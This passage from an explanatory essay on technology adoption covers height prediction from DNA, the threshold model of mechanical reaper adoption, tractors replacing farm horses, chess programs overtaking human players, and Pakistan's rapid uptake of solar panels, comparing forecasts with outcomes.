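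Accuracy is much lower in the other ancestry groups they tested, at 14% to 24%. Three quarters of the people in their study had mainly European ancestry, and a predictor works less well the more its users differ from the people in the training data. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* describes the same problem among Latinos in the United States. The accuracy of height prediction therefore follows several curves at different stages, which a single figure doesn't show.

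Researchers have recently turned to rare variants, which chips mostly miss. In November 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues reported on full genomes from about 350,000 UK Biobank volunteers. On average across 34 traits and diseases, common variants accounted for 68% of the heritability estimated from relatives, and rare ones for another 20%. Predictors could therefore pass the present limit, but each rare variant occurs in few people, so researchers will need very large numbers of full genomes to estimate its effect. The gains so far are modest. In *PRS-CARV*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) improved the prediction of blood fats by 2% to 11% by adding rare variants.

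Other traits are further behind. In 2018 Hsu thought that similar predictions might be possible for most traits in as little as five years, according to Genes to Genomes' *From sequence to centimeters*. Yengo and colleagues roughly calculated that matching the progress on height would take about 10 million people for inflammatory bowel disease, 35 million for schizophrenia and 50 million for body-mass index.

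Height can also be predicted at almost no cost from the parents' heights. Their average explains about 44% of the variation, practically the same as the best DNA predictor. Combining the two raises this to 55%, because DNA can also distinguish between siblings, whose parents' average is the same. A DNA test offers little to a family curious about a child's adult height, whereas a prenatal blood test could let a pregnant woman with a high-risk screening result avoid an invasive procedure.

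## Reapers, tractors and farm horses

In 1966 the economic historian Paul David used the threshold model to explain why American farmers suddenly adopted the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Reapers had been on sale since the 1830s, but few farmers bought one until the 1850s, when sales rose sharply. David argued that a reaper paid for itself only on a farm that grew enough grain, and that in the 1850s the acreage needed fell close to that of an ordinary farm.

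### The threshold farm

A reaper cost its owner about the same each year whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, but the wages it saved rose with every acre. The smallest farm on which it paid is therefore

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the machine ÷ wages saved per acre.

David assumed that a reaper lasted ten years and that interest was 6%. Depreciation was then 10% of the price each year, and interest on an average balance of half the price added 3%. Each acre cut by machine instead of by hand saved 0.273 of a day's work. In 1849–53 a reaper cost as much as 97.6 days of a farm worker's wages, so the threshold was 0.13 × 97.6 ÷ 0.273, or 46.5 acres. Wages then rose faster than the price of reapers. In 1854–57 a reaper cost only 73.8 days' wages, and the threshold fell to 35.1 acres. Meanwhile, the average grain area of an Illinois farm grew from about 25 acres to about 30.

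The average farm was still too small, but many farms were larger than average. If the logarithms of their grain acreages followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, the share of farms above the threshold would have risen from 9% to 29% in about five years.

David compared the threshold only with the average farm, so the study could not predict how many reapers farmers would buy. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, used the whole range of farm sizes in Ontario, where reapers spread a decade later than in the United States. The model's estimates followed the actual spread of the machines. Better designs, including a reaper that needed one operator instead of two, contributed most to this spread, followed by farm size. Wages and prices, which David had ranked first, contributed least. Pomfret also found a critical region in the distribution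 of farm sizes. Once the threshold reached that region, changes in wages or farm size that had previously made little difference created many new buyers.

### Sharing a reaper

Alan Olmstead criticised David's assumptions in 1975 and defended those criticisms in *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (Olmstead, 1979). Correcting two of David's figures raised the threshold by about 93%, to roughly 90 acres before the rise in wages and 68 after it. With the same spread of farm sizes as above, only about 5% of farms would have been large enough even in the later period. The threshold rose so much because a reaper's yearly cost depends heavily on how long it lasts and on the interest rate. A reaper that lasts five years and is bought at 10% interest costs 25% of its price each year, compared with 13% under David's figures.

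A more basic problem is that a farmer didn't need to own a whole reaper. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) collected data on early buyers and found that surprisingly many had small farms. Neighbours shared reapers, and local hire markets developed. By sharing a machine, two average Illinois farms, with 50 acres of grain between them, could have passed David's threshold even before wages rose. Four could have passed Olmstead's higher threshold and still brought in the harvest on time, since Pomfret estimates that a reaper could cut about 110 acres in a season.

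Wages still matter when farmers share a machine, because the partners have to save enough labour to pay for it. Sharing may also have mattered less in some places. Pomfret examined sharing in Ontario and found no evidence there that invalidated the threshold model.

### Horses and tractors from 1910 to 1960

Farmers had hardly any tractors in 1910. The number of horses and mules on American farms kept growing until it peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, then fell for four decades.

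| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | More than 25 million | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 18.7 million | 13.5% | 40.0% |
| 1940 | About 14.5 million | 23.1% | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 46.9% | 87.7% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 72.3% (1959) | 96.6% |

The last two columns come from Olmstead and Rhode (2001), *Reshaping the Landscape*. Most of the animal counts come from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and Marketplace (2013). Tractors increased from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, when they outnumbered horses and mules for the first time in a farm census (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

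Tractors took about 32 years to go from 10% to 90% of farm pulling power. They spread more slowly from farm to farm, because large farms tended to buy first, and in 1969 nearly a fifth of farms still had no tractor. Tractors also added a great deal of new power to farms. Between 1920 and 1940 the total power of tractors grew almost tenfold, while that of horses and mules fell by only 35%.

### Why farmers waited

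The steepest fall in tractor prices came too early to explain when most farmers bought tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, report that prices changed little after the mid-1920s, even after adjusting for quality.

Wages explain part of the delay. Adjusted for inflation, farm wages stayed about level from 1910 to 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses required more labour than tractors, partly because someone had to feed and look after them even when they weren't working. Olmstead and Rhode cite government estimates that tractors saved American farmers 1.7 billion hours of work in 1944, including 760 million hours of caring for animals.

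Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers can rent anything they need, so no farm is too small to use a tractor. Given actual wages, prices and quality improvements, the model closely matches the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. If wages are held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. If tractors never improve, the shortfall is severe, especially after 1940.

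The model fits partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose parameters to match the figures for 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity over time so that its output always matched the actual figures. Horses also disappear faster after 1940 in the model than they really did. Even so, it shows that farmers could have had good reasons to wait, so slow adoption doesn't prove they were ignorant or short of credit.

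The price of horses is more disputed. Olmstead and Rhode show that horse prices, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, almost as fast as tractor prices. Feed became cheaper too, partly because farmers with tractors could sell crops from land that had fed their horses. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925, although only 1.3% of farms there had a tractor. Caterpillar dealers in California lowered horse prices in the South by shipping animals there that farmers had traded in for tractors.

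Olmstead and Rhode think cheaper horses delayed the tractor, particularly in the South. Manuelli and Seshadri find that keeping horse prices at their 1910 level makes hardly any difference in their model, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using it. Their finding doesn't rule out a delay from cheaper feed, which was a much larger expense.

### Tractors that could not work in corn

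For many farms, no fall in price would have been enough. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, explains that early tractors had low bodies and wheels a fixed distance apart. They could plough a field or pull a harvester through wheat, but couldn't weed between rows of growing corn without crushing the plants. A 1922 study found that such a tractor could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops such as corn. The remaining work on a corn farm required four to six horses, and five or six could run the whole farm without a tractor, so a farmer who bought one could get rid of two horses at most.

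International Harvester solved the problem with the Farmall, which had a high body and adjustable wheels and went on general sale in 1925. The company's executives had voted to stop funding the project in 1921, and it survived only on money that the president had set aside. Ford, then the largest tractor maker, had no such project. Nobody could have used the falling price of Ford's tractors to predict when the Farmall would go on sale.

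The general-purpose tractor reached most buyers only in the 1930s. Of the tractors that the four main manufacturers made from 1917 to 1928, 96% were of the old type, but more than 85% of those they made from 1933 to 1940 were general-purpose models. In the late 1920s tractors spread fastest in counties that grew a lot of wheat, and in the 1930s in counties that grew a lot of corn. Gross finds this pattern even after allowing for farm size, local wages, credit and government relief. If corn counties had adopted the early tractors as quickly as wheat counties did, the Midwest would have had about a quarter more of them in 1930.

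Farmers with tractors often kept horses for the jobs that tractors couldn't do. In 1940, 18.6% of farms had both, and only 4.5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. Improved tractors then took over one job after another. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling, and a driveshaft that powered towed equipment made them better at harvesting. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses, according to Olmstead and Rhode. By 1954, 37.6% of farms had only tractors, 20.4% had both and 17.4% had only draft animals. The rest had neither, and some of these hired a contractor with a tractor.

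Olmstead and Rhode also tried to measure how much each cause contributed to the spread of tractors between 1920 and 1960. Larger farms explain about 8% of it on their statistical scale, and the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains another 22%. Most of the rest is a change over time that they can't break down further with their data, though better designs are a likely cause. Larger farms were also partly a result of adoption. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average.

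### Could steady engines have removed the horses?

The farm counts fell from 18.7 million in 1930 to USDA's 7.6 million in 1950, a drop of 59% rather than the 90% Jones describes. Even between 1940 and 1960 they fell by only about 79%. Numbers took from the 1918 peak until about 1960 to fall by almost 90%.

But if the switch had taken 20 years, engines would have become 44% better in that time, at Jones's rate of 20% a decade. According to the transition-time formula, this improvement alone could take adoption from 10% to 90% only if the spread of thresholds were as small as 0.14, or about 14%.

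Farms varied much more than that. In Olmstead and Rhode's data, state averages of cropland per farm from 1920 to 1959 have a spread of 0.72. Some of that spread comes from growth over time, but the averages also leave out differences between neighbouring farms. If thresholds varied as much as these acreages and engines improved at Jones's rate, adoption would have taken about a century to rise from 10% to 90%.

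Farm size is only an indirect measure of thresholds, since small farms could hire tractors. Contractors did about 44% of the ploughing done with gasoline tractors in the western United States and Canada in 1905–09. Hiring would have made farms' thresholds more alike, but it couldn't help a corn farmer whose crop the available tractors would crush. A 14% spread in thresholds is therefore very hard to believe.

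Tractors with internal combustion engines replaced farm horses, so a forecaster following the steam engines in Jones's example would have been watching the wrong technology. Steam tractors appeared around 1870, but they were heavy, expensive and liable to explode, and Gross says they never seriously threatened horses.

Rising wages could account for much of the transition's speed. When wages double in ten years, their logarithm rises by 0.069 a year, nearly four times as fast as Jones's engines improved. If the cost of using horses had risen at that rate while tractors improved at the engine rate, even a spread of 0.72 would have produced a transition of about 21 years. The real effect must have been smaller, because feed was part of the cost of using horses and tractors needed paid drivers too. Wages rose this fast only in the 1940s, when tractors already supplied most farm power.

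Horses in towns and elsewhere off the farm fit Jones's description much better. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 89% in 15 years. The land used to feed them shrank from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930, which supports those estimates. Cars and trucks had largely replaced these horses before the period Jones describes, and the surplus helped make horses cheaper for farmers.

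On farms, the timing of the decline also depended on how long horses lived. A farmer who owned a healthy horse had already paid for it and could use it for years, but a breeder had to decide whether to raise a new one. Olmstead and Rhode therefore compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a colt. This ratio fell sharply in the early 1920s, and so did breeding. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and male donkeys typically fell by more than two thirds in a decade. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15% to 30% of the power farmers were adding, but in 1930 horses and mules still supplied 60% of the power farmers had.

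Farmers mostly let their old horses live out their lives. Of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only about 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. The decline therefore showed up much earlier in the number of colts than in the number of horses. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture reported in its yearbook that breeders were raising only half of the 1.3 million colts a year that farms needed to replace their animals. At the time, farms still had more than 18 million horses and mules.

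## Chess computers and human players

Chess players and programs both have numerical ratings, so it is easier to date when programs overtook human players than when tractors replaced horses. The ratings support Jones's claim that programs improved by about 50 points a year, but not the claim that a typical grandmaster still won 90% of games against computers in 2000.

### What a rating predicts

In the Elo system, a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated x points above an opponent has

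expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−x/400)).

Equally rated players each expect to score 50%. A player with a lead of 200 rating points expects to score 76%, and one with a lead of 382 expects 90%. Players who do better than expected gain rating points, and those who do worse lose them. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual benchmarks as 2200 for a master, 2500 for a grandmaster and 2800 for a handful of the best players in history.

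For a human's expected score to fall from 90% to 10%, a program has to gain 763 points, going from 382 below the human to 382 above. At 50 points a year, that takes 15 years. Jones's ten years would require 76 points a year. Draws make the gap larger, because a grandmaster who expects to score 90% might win 80% of the games and draw the rest.

### Faster search and better software

A chess program looks at its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It gives each final position a score and works backward, assuming that both sides choose their best moves. A ply is one move by one side. A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so searching one ply deeper means examining about 38 times as many positions. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this to about six times as many by skipping the remaining replies to a move once the program has found one that refutes it.

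In the 1970s programmers noticed that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). If a ply requires six times the speed, doubling the speed adds 0.39 of a ply (ln 2 ÷ ln 6), or about 77 points. Computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would therefore have gained about 50 points a year from hardware alone.

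The gains shrank as programs improved. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured the 200 points per ply by having the chess machine Belle play itself at different depths, but a later experiment found diminishing returns beyond seven plies. Deep Thought, which Hsu and colleagues built as graduate students, examined 750,000 positions a second and had a rating of 2552 in 1990. Its successor at IBM, Deep Blue, examined 200 million a second in 1997. These eight doublings in speed should have added about 620 points. Regan estimates a rating of 2850, give or take 190, from the quality of Deep Blue's moves that year. The gain was therefore nearer 300 points, or 37 per doubling.

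Some of those 300 points came from better chess knowledge. In a 1996 match, Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was tied with Deep Blue after four games, then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* that, for the rematch, the Deep Blue team put more chess knowledge onto its chips and treated speed as secondary.

Better software also improved chess machines without faster hardware. Hans Berliner reported that the rating of his machine Hitech rose from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 in 1990 on the same hardware (Berliner and Hsu (1990)), a gain of about 53 points a year. Later programs examined unpromising moves less deeply, so searching an extra ply required less than twice the work instead of six times. Doubling the speed then let a program search at least one ply deeper, which makes it hard to separate the contributions of hardware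 and software. In a 2014 experiment that Regan cites, a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware 50 times as fast.

### When would a machine beat the champion?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. People had been predicting such a win for four decades. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the best-known early forecast, from 1958, that a computer would be champion within ten years. In 1968 the computer scientist John McCarthy bet David Levy, a Scottish champion, that a program would beat Levy within a decade. Levy won the bet in 1978, though the program won one of their six games and drew another, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025).

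Later forecasters could extrapolate from ratings. The online discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) reports a forecast that Levy made in 1986 and a 1989 survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players.

| Forecast | Expected date | Basis | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | By 1968 | Pace of early research | 29 years early |
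| Levy, 1986 | 1994 | Ratings from 1967 to 1985 | 3 years early |
| Survey, 1989 | Median about 2000, mean 2005 | Judgement | 3 and 8 years late |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Perhaps 1992 | Planned search speed | 5 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, 1993 | 2010–2020 | Difficulty of judging positions | 13 to 23 years late |

In the 1989 survey, three years after drawing the graph, Levy guessed 2014, and would have done better to trust the graph. Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, changed his guess from 2000 to the 2010s after struggling to teach the program when a certain kind of pawn was worth defending. The weakness was real, but Hyatt underestimated how well a machine could play despite it. Kasparov was further off. In January 1988 he was asked whether a computer would beat any grandmaster before 2000 and answered "No way", but Deep Thought did so ten months later.

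Hsu and colleagues made the clearest forecast from hardware. They planned a machine 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought and expected it to reach a rating of about 3400, assuming a gain of 200 points for each extra ply of search. The machine took five years longer than they hoped, reached a fifth of the planned speed and gained fewer points per doubling of speed. Their projection had put it 500 points above Kasparov's record, so they were still right that a much faster machine could win despite these errors. In the same year as their forecast, Berliner's group concluded from its own experiments that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Blue's win doesn't settle whether Berliner's group was right, because Deep Blue had both deeper search and more knowledge.

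These comparisons also depend on taking 1997 as the right year. The match was level before the last game, so Kasparov would have won the match with a win in that game. Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue only among the world's top four players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2006, when a program first passed the highest human rating. By that standard, the survey's mean was only a year early and Levy's extrapolation 12 years early.

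### Was the change sudden?

The longest series of program ratings comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on ordinary computers. Its top program was rated 1631 in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and 2755 in January 2003, according to ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003). The leader reached 2902 in 2006, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) lists a new leader at 3610. The average gain from 1984 to 2023 is about 51 points a year, almost exactly Jones's figure.

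The date when computers overtook humans depends on which player and which machine are compared. For home computers, the table interpolates between these ratings. For the strongest machines of any kind, it uses ratings of 2000 in 1979, 2200 in 1983, 2552 for Deep Thought and an estimated 2850 for Deep Blue.

| Human player | Opponent | Human's expected score falls from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster rated 2500 | Strongest machine of any kind | About 1981 to 1997 |
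| Grandmaster rated 2500 | Best program on a home computer | About 1992 to 2006 |
| Kasparov at his peak of 2851 | Best program on a home computer | About 1998 to 2009–2013 |

An ordinary grandmaster took about 15 years to fall behind, as the formula predicts. By 2000 that grandmaster would have scored only about 40% against a good home computer, not 90%. Jones's dates fit best for a world champion playing a home computer. Even then, a ten-year transition depends on a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes that jump partly to the Swedish testers' switch to faster computers. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of normal progress anywhere in the series from 1984 to 2018.

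The dates in the table could be wrong by a few years, because programs on the Swedish list earn their ratings mostly against each other. The testers lowered the whole list six times in the 1980s to match human ratings. In 2000 they subtracted another 100 points because the top programs' ratings still seemed too high, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*. The ratings of the strongest machines also mix American and international scales.

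Results in actual games against the very best players changed more slowly than the list suggests. Machines scored 33% against Kasparov in 1996 and 58% in 1997. They drew all three matches against Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and 2003, and scored 67% against Kramnik, then world champion, in 2006. These matches lasted only four to eight games each, and the later machines were commercial programs rather than successors to Deep Blue. Nobody has organised a major match of this kind since, so the later part of the decline is known only from ratings.

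Computers took much longer to cross the whole human range. AI Impacts estimates 49 years, from a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, although the 1957 figure comes from a chart without a stated source. Programs caught up with average tournament players around 1966, experts in 1979 and masters in 1983. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by November 1989 only the 100 or so strongest players in the world could expect to beat the best machines. Most chess players had therefore lost their advantage over computers well before the match that made headlines.

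A long match turns a program's gradual improvement into a more sudden change in who wins. Suppose a human and a program play 25 games, with no draws and each result independent of the others. The program needs an expected score of 62% per game to have a 90% chance of winning the match. Its chance of winning the match rises from 10% to 90% as its rating rises by about 175 points, which takes three and a half years at 50 points a year. Someone who looked only at who won long matches would see a change about four times as fast as someone who followed the scores.

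### Human chess after 1997

Players were using strong machines to prepare even before the machines overtook them. In 1989, the grandmaster Kevin Spraggett used Deep Thought as an assistant for a world championship qualifying match, with no visible effect on the result. Chess programs, now called engines, have since become standard tools for preparing openings. Stafford argues in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that human play improved once anyone could practise against them. The evidence is a study that measured how often players in 125 years of tournament games chose the same move as the engine Stockfish. Some of that agreement may come from memorising an engine's openings rather than playing better without help.

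According to Dear Hueman's *AI vs human chess*, a human working with an engine could for a time beat an engine alone, but engines later overtook these teams too. The rules of chess had not changed, but humans could no longer improve a machine's play.

Cheating became a serious problem as strong programs got small enough to carry. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, a program for handheld devices, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament against human players. Investigators can compare a suspect's moves with an engine's and check whether the play was much better than the player's rating predicts. Regan's slides *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* describe this approach, which combines measuring past play with predicting future play. But a few games provide limited evidence. Even with 205 of Deep Blue's moves from the 1997 match, Regan could estimate its rating only to within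 190 points.

Professional chess survived this. People still follow tournaments and a world championship between humans, and Magnus Carlsen set the record human rating of 2882 in 2014, long after engines had become stronger. Farmers didn't care whether a horse or a tractor pulled the plough, but chess spectators want to see a contest between people, with nerves, rivalries and mistakes, and a stronger engine doesn't supply that, however cheap it is.

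The rules also protect human players. Deep Thought tied for first place with Anthony Miles at a California tournament in 1988, but Miles took the whole $10,000 first prize because machines couldn't win money. The 1958 forecast of a computer champion had included the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition". Organisers could keep such rules because their audience wanted to watch humans play, whereas a farm that banned tractors would have had higher costs than its neighbours.

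People now turn to engines for chess work that they value for its accuracy. A player who wants to know the best move in a difficult position uses an engine, whereas the best available adviser was once a stronger human. The trend in engines' ratings could help a forecaster predict when engines would give better advice than grandmasters, but not whether people would stop paying to watch grandmasters play.

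## Solar panels in Pakistan

As solar panels became cheaper in Pakistan, electricity from the national grid became much more expensive, and millions of households, farms and businesses began generating their own. Chess programs, by contrast, caught up with human players who stayed about as strong as before.

Pakistan imported 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of Chinese solar panels in 2021, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Chinese solar panel imports to Pakistan are soaring this year* (2025). Carbon Brief's *Saudi Arabia's surprisingly large imports of solar panels from China* reports that it imported 8 GW in 2023 and 17 GW in 2024. Demand on the grid peaks at only about 30 GW. *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026), a study from the think tanks Ember and Renewables First, estimates that customers installed 27 GW in the two years to June 2025. Over those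 two years, the share of Pakistan's electricity from customers' own panels rose from 10% to 28%.

Most of these panels don't appear in official statistics, so estimates of the total vary. For mid-2025 they range from 27.5 GW, based on satellite images, to 38 GW, the figure Jones and colleagues use. China had shipped 47 GW to Pakistan by then.

Panel imports have since slowed. Pakistan bought about 4 GW in the second half of 2025, 22% less than a year earlier, and spent less on panels in December than in any month for about four years. Business Recorder's *Solar adoption* attributes this to full warehouses rather than weak demand, estimating that importers still had 17 to 18 GW to sell. Battery imports grew from 1.4 gigawatt-hours in 2024 to 4.6 in 2025, according to ESS News' *Pakistan imports 4.6 GWh of BESS in 2025* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Battery storage imports cross 4.5GW in H1*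 (2026) suggests that imports in the first half of 2026 nearly matched those in all of 2025, though its cumulative total is too low to be consistent with the earlier figures.

### An uneven fall in panel prices

The price of solar modules fell by an average of 13% a year between 1956 and 2013. *Pakistan's Solar Surge* (Bazilian and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that the price of panels imported into Pakistan then fell from $0.35 a watt in 2017 to about $0.08 in 2025, which is a decline of 17% a year. Farmer and Lafond's method, with their estimates for solar modules and correlated shocks, would have predicted $0.16 for 2025, with a 90% range from $0.06 to $0.44. The actual price was half the central forecast but within the range, and it would still be just within the range after adjusting for inflation.

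Most of the price fall came in a single year. In mid-2023 good Chinese panels sold for about $0.24 a watt, after falling only 6% a year since 2017. By mid-2024 panels in Pakistan cost $0.10 a watt. Renewables First & Herald Analytics' *The Great Solar Rush in Pakistan* (2024) explains that Chinese factories were making more than they could sell, while trade barriers kept many panels out of the United States and Europe. Pakistani traders in rice and cement started importing panels for a quick profit, and some sold at a loss to clear their stock.

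### Two prices moving apart

Grid tariffs rose by 155% in rupees between 2021 and 2024, or 37% a year. In dollars they rose by only 46% over the same period, because the rupee fell from about 160 to the dollar in mid-2021 to about 280 in mid-2024. On a logarithmic scale, tariffs in rupees rose by 0.31 a year, while panel prices fell by 0.18 a year from 2017 to 2025. Based on these rates, tariffs seem to account for 63% of the yearly change in the ratio of tariffs to panel prices, but the two rates cover different years and are in different currencies.

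Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the 2017 and 2023 panel prices gives an estimate of about $0.27 a watt for 2021. By that estimate, panel prices fell by a factor of 2.7 in the three years to mid-2024. The price of the grid electricity they replaced rose by a factor of 1.46 over the same period, so grid electricity became 3.9 times as expensive relative to panels.

Panels are only part of the cost of a solar system, which also needs an inverter, a frame, wiring and labour. IEEFA's *The Future of Net-Metered Solar Power in Pakistan* (2024), a report from an energy finance institute, puts panels at about 40% of the total. If the other costs stayed the same in dollars, the whole system became 40% cheaper, and its price relative to grid electricity fell by a factor of 2.4.

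| Change from mid-2021 to mid-2024, in natural logarithms | In dollars | In rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the price of panels | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Fall in the price of a whole system | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| Rise in the grid tariff | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Solar's share of the change, counting panels only | 73% | 32% |
| Solar's share of the change, counting the whole system | 58% | None |

The total change is the same in either currency, but how much of it is attributed to solar prices and how much to electricity prices depends on the currency used. In rupees, a solar system cost slightly more in 2024 than in 2021, while household electricity cost two and a half times as much. Without the fall in panel prices, the system would have cost 75% more in rupees. The weak rupee also raised electricity tariffs, because the government had promised many power stations payments linked to the dollar.

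Buyers in Pakistan usually judge a system by its payback period, the time its savings take to equal its cost. IEEFA calculated a payback period of 2 to 4 years for typical systems in 2024. Multiplying by 2.4 gives roughly 5 to 10 years at 2021 prices.

The moving-rival formula shows how much the rising tariff could speed up adoption. Suppose buyers' thresholds have a spread of 0.5. If panel prices had fallen at their long-run rate of 0.10 a year and dollar tariffs had stayed constant, going from 10% to 90% adoption would have taken at least 20 years. At the average rate at which panel prices and tariffs moved apart, it would take a little over four.

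Farmers switched even faster than that. In 2022, diesel engines powered 79% of Pakistan's tube wells, which pump groundwater onto fields, and hardly any ran on solar. Jones and colleagues report that by 2025, 61% ran on solar and 28% on diesel. Electricity from a diesel generator costs about 120 rupees per kilowatt-hour, three times the usual grid price. With solar panels, farmers can pump water during the day without buying a battery.

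### Why buyers could act so quickly

Pakistan charged no import duty or sales tax on solar panels until mid-2025. It also had net metering, which lets customers subtract the electricity they send to the grid from what they take. But net metering had existed since 2015, and customers added only 50 megawatts under it between 2016 and 2019, according to IEEFA's *Rationalizing Incentives for Solar PV in Pakistan* (2024). Even in 2025, net metering covered only about a sixth of the solar capacity that Bazilian and Chattopadhyay count. Most owners used their own electricity and sold none, so net metering can't explain most of the boom.

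Power cuts gave people another reason to buy panels. Customers of the utility that serves Lahore lost power for about 50 hours in the year to June 2025, and several other utilities did considerably worse. Cuts had been more severe in the early 2010s, when some people went without power for 12 to 18 hours a day. Solar was still expensive then, so those who could afford an alternative bought diesel generators and backup batteries.

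Import restrictions may have made the change more sudden. From mid-2022 to early 2023, the government limited imports to save foreign currency, and traders struggled to get the bank guarantees they needed. In mid-2023 panels still cost up to $0.32 a watt in Pakistan, a third more than the Chinese export price. Buyers then benefited from the end of the shortage and the fall in world prices at about the same time.

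Households could also start small. The average solar household has 2.4 kilowatts, or about five panels, which would have cost around $240 at the mid-2024 import price. Nobody had to approve the overall expansion, and households, factories and farmers could install panels without waiting for one another. The 525-megawatt Nandipur gas plant, by contrast, took eight years from government approval to commercial operation, and a coal plant at Jamshoro took 12.

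WRI, an environmental research organisation, describes how self-taught electricians learned to install panels from YouTube and WhatsApp groups, and how people became more confident about buying after seeing their neighbours' bills fall. This is the word-of-mouth effect of the epidemic model, which operated alongside the change in prices. Because many installers had no formal training, some systems may fail early. Pakistan had certified only 689 installers by early 2025, despite more than 143,000 installations in the previous eight months.

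Only about 18% of households have solar, mostly those with higher incomes. Households that use a lot of electricity pay up to 18 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while rooftop solar costs about 5 cents. Poorer households often pay subsidised tariffs, so they save less from solar. They also find it harder to raise the money for it.

### When customers leave the grid

Much of the cost of Pakistan's grid is fixed. The government must pay many power stations for being available, whether or not anyone uses their electricity. When customers buy less electricity, utilities have to spread these payments over fewer units, so the price per unit rises. Higher prices give the remaining customers more reason to leave, a cycle analysts call a "utility death spiral".

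Grid sales fell from 124.6 billion kilowatt-hours in the year to June 2022 to 109.7 billion two years later, according to *Pakistan's rooftop solar boom* (REN21). The fixed payments exceeded 2 trillion rupees in 2024, or about 18 rupees for each kilowatt-hour sold, compared with 16 rupees if sales had stayed at the earlier level. Lost sales therefore account for only a small part of the rise in tariffs, and solar caused only some of the lost sales, since the economy was also weak.

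This feedback would strengthen if more customers left. Suppose 18 rupees of a 40-rupee tariff are fixed costs, the remaining customers have to cover them all, and thresholds again have a spread of 0.5. When the grid has lost a tenth of its sales, each departing customer causes about 0.2 others to leave. When it has lost half, each causes about one other to leave, and the process can then sustain itself.

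So far, few customers have left the grid completely, because panels produce nothing at night. Most solar electricity has met new demand. Between the year ending June 2023 and the year ending June 2025, annual solar generation rose by 36 billion kilowatt-hours, but grid generation fell by only 3%. Cheap daytime power let people use fans and air conditioners they couldn't afford to run before, and farmers pumped more water, which increases the risk of depleting the groundwater.

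The government became concerned that customers with net metering were shifting the cost of the grid onto everyone else. It estimated that they had shifted 159 billion rupees by December 2024. In mid-2025 it put a 10% sales tax on imported panels, but this added only about one cent a watt. At a tariff of 40 rupees per kilowatt-hour, a panel produces enough electricity to cover the tax in less than three weeks.

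A larger change came in February 2026, when the regulator replaced net metering with net billing. Utilities now buy surplus solar electricity at the average cost of the energy they purchase, which was around 10 rupees per unit when the government was considering the change. A household that exports half its output could save 40 rupees on every unit under net metering. At an export price of 10 rupees, it gains an average of 25 rupees per unit, which lengthens a three-year payback to 4.8 years. That is still a good return, and IEEFA had calculated that nearly all systems would pay back within five years under the proposed changes.

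Jones and colleagues expect net billing to encourage people to buy batteries, which would limit how much demand returns to the grid. They estimate that electricity from a home system with a medium-sized battery costs about 20 rupees per unit. A household that stores its surplus for the evening avoids buying electricity at 40 rupees per unit, whereas selling the surplus would earn only 10.

### Who saw it coming

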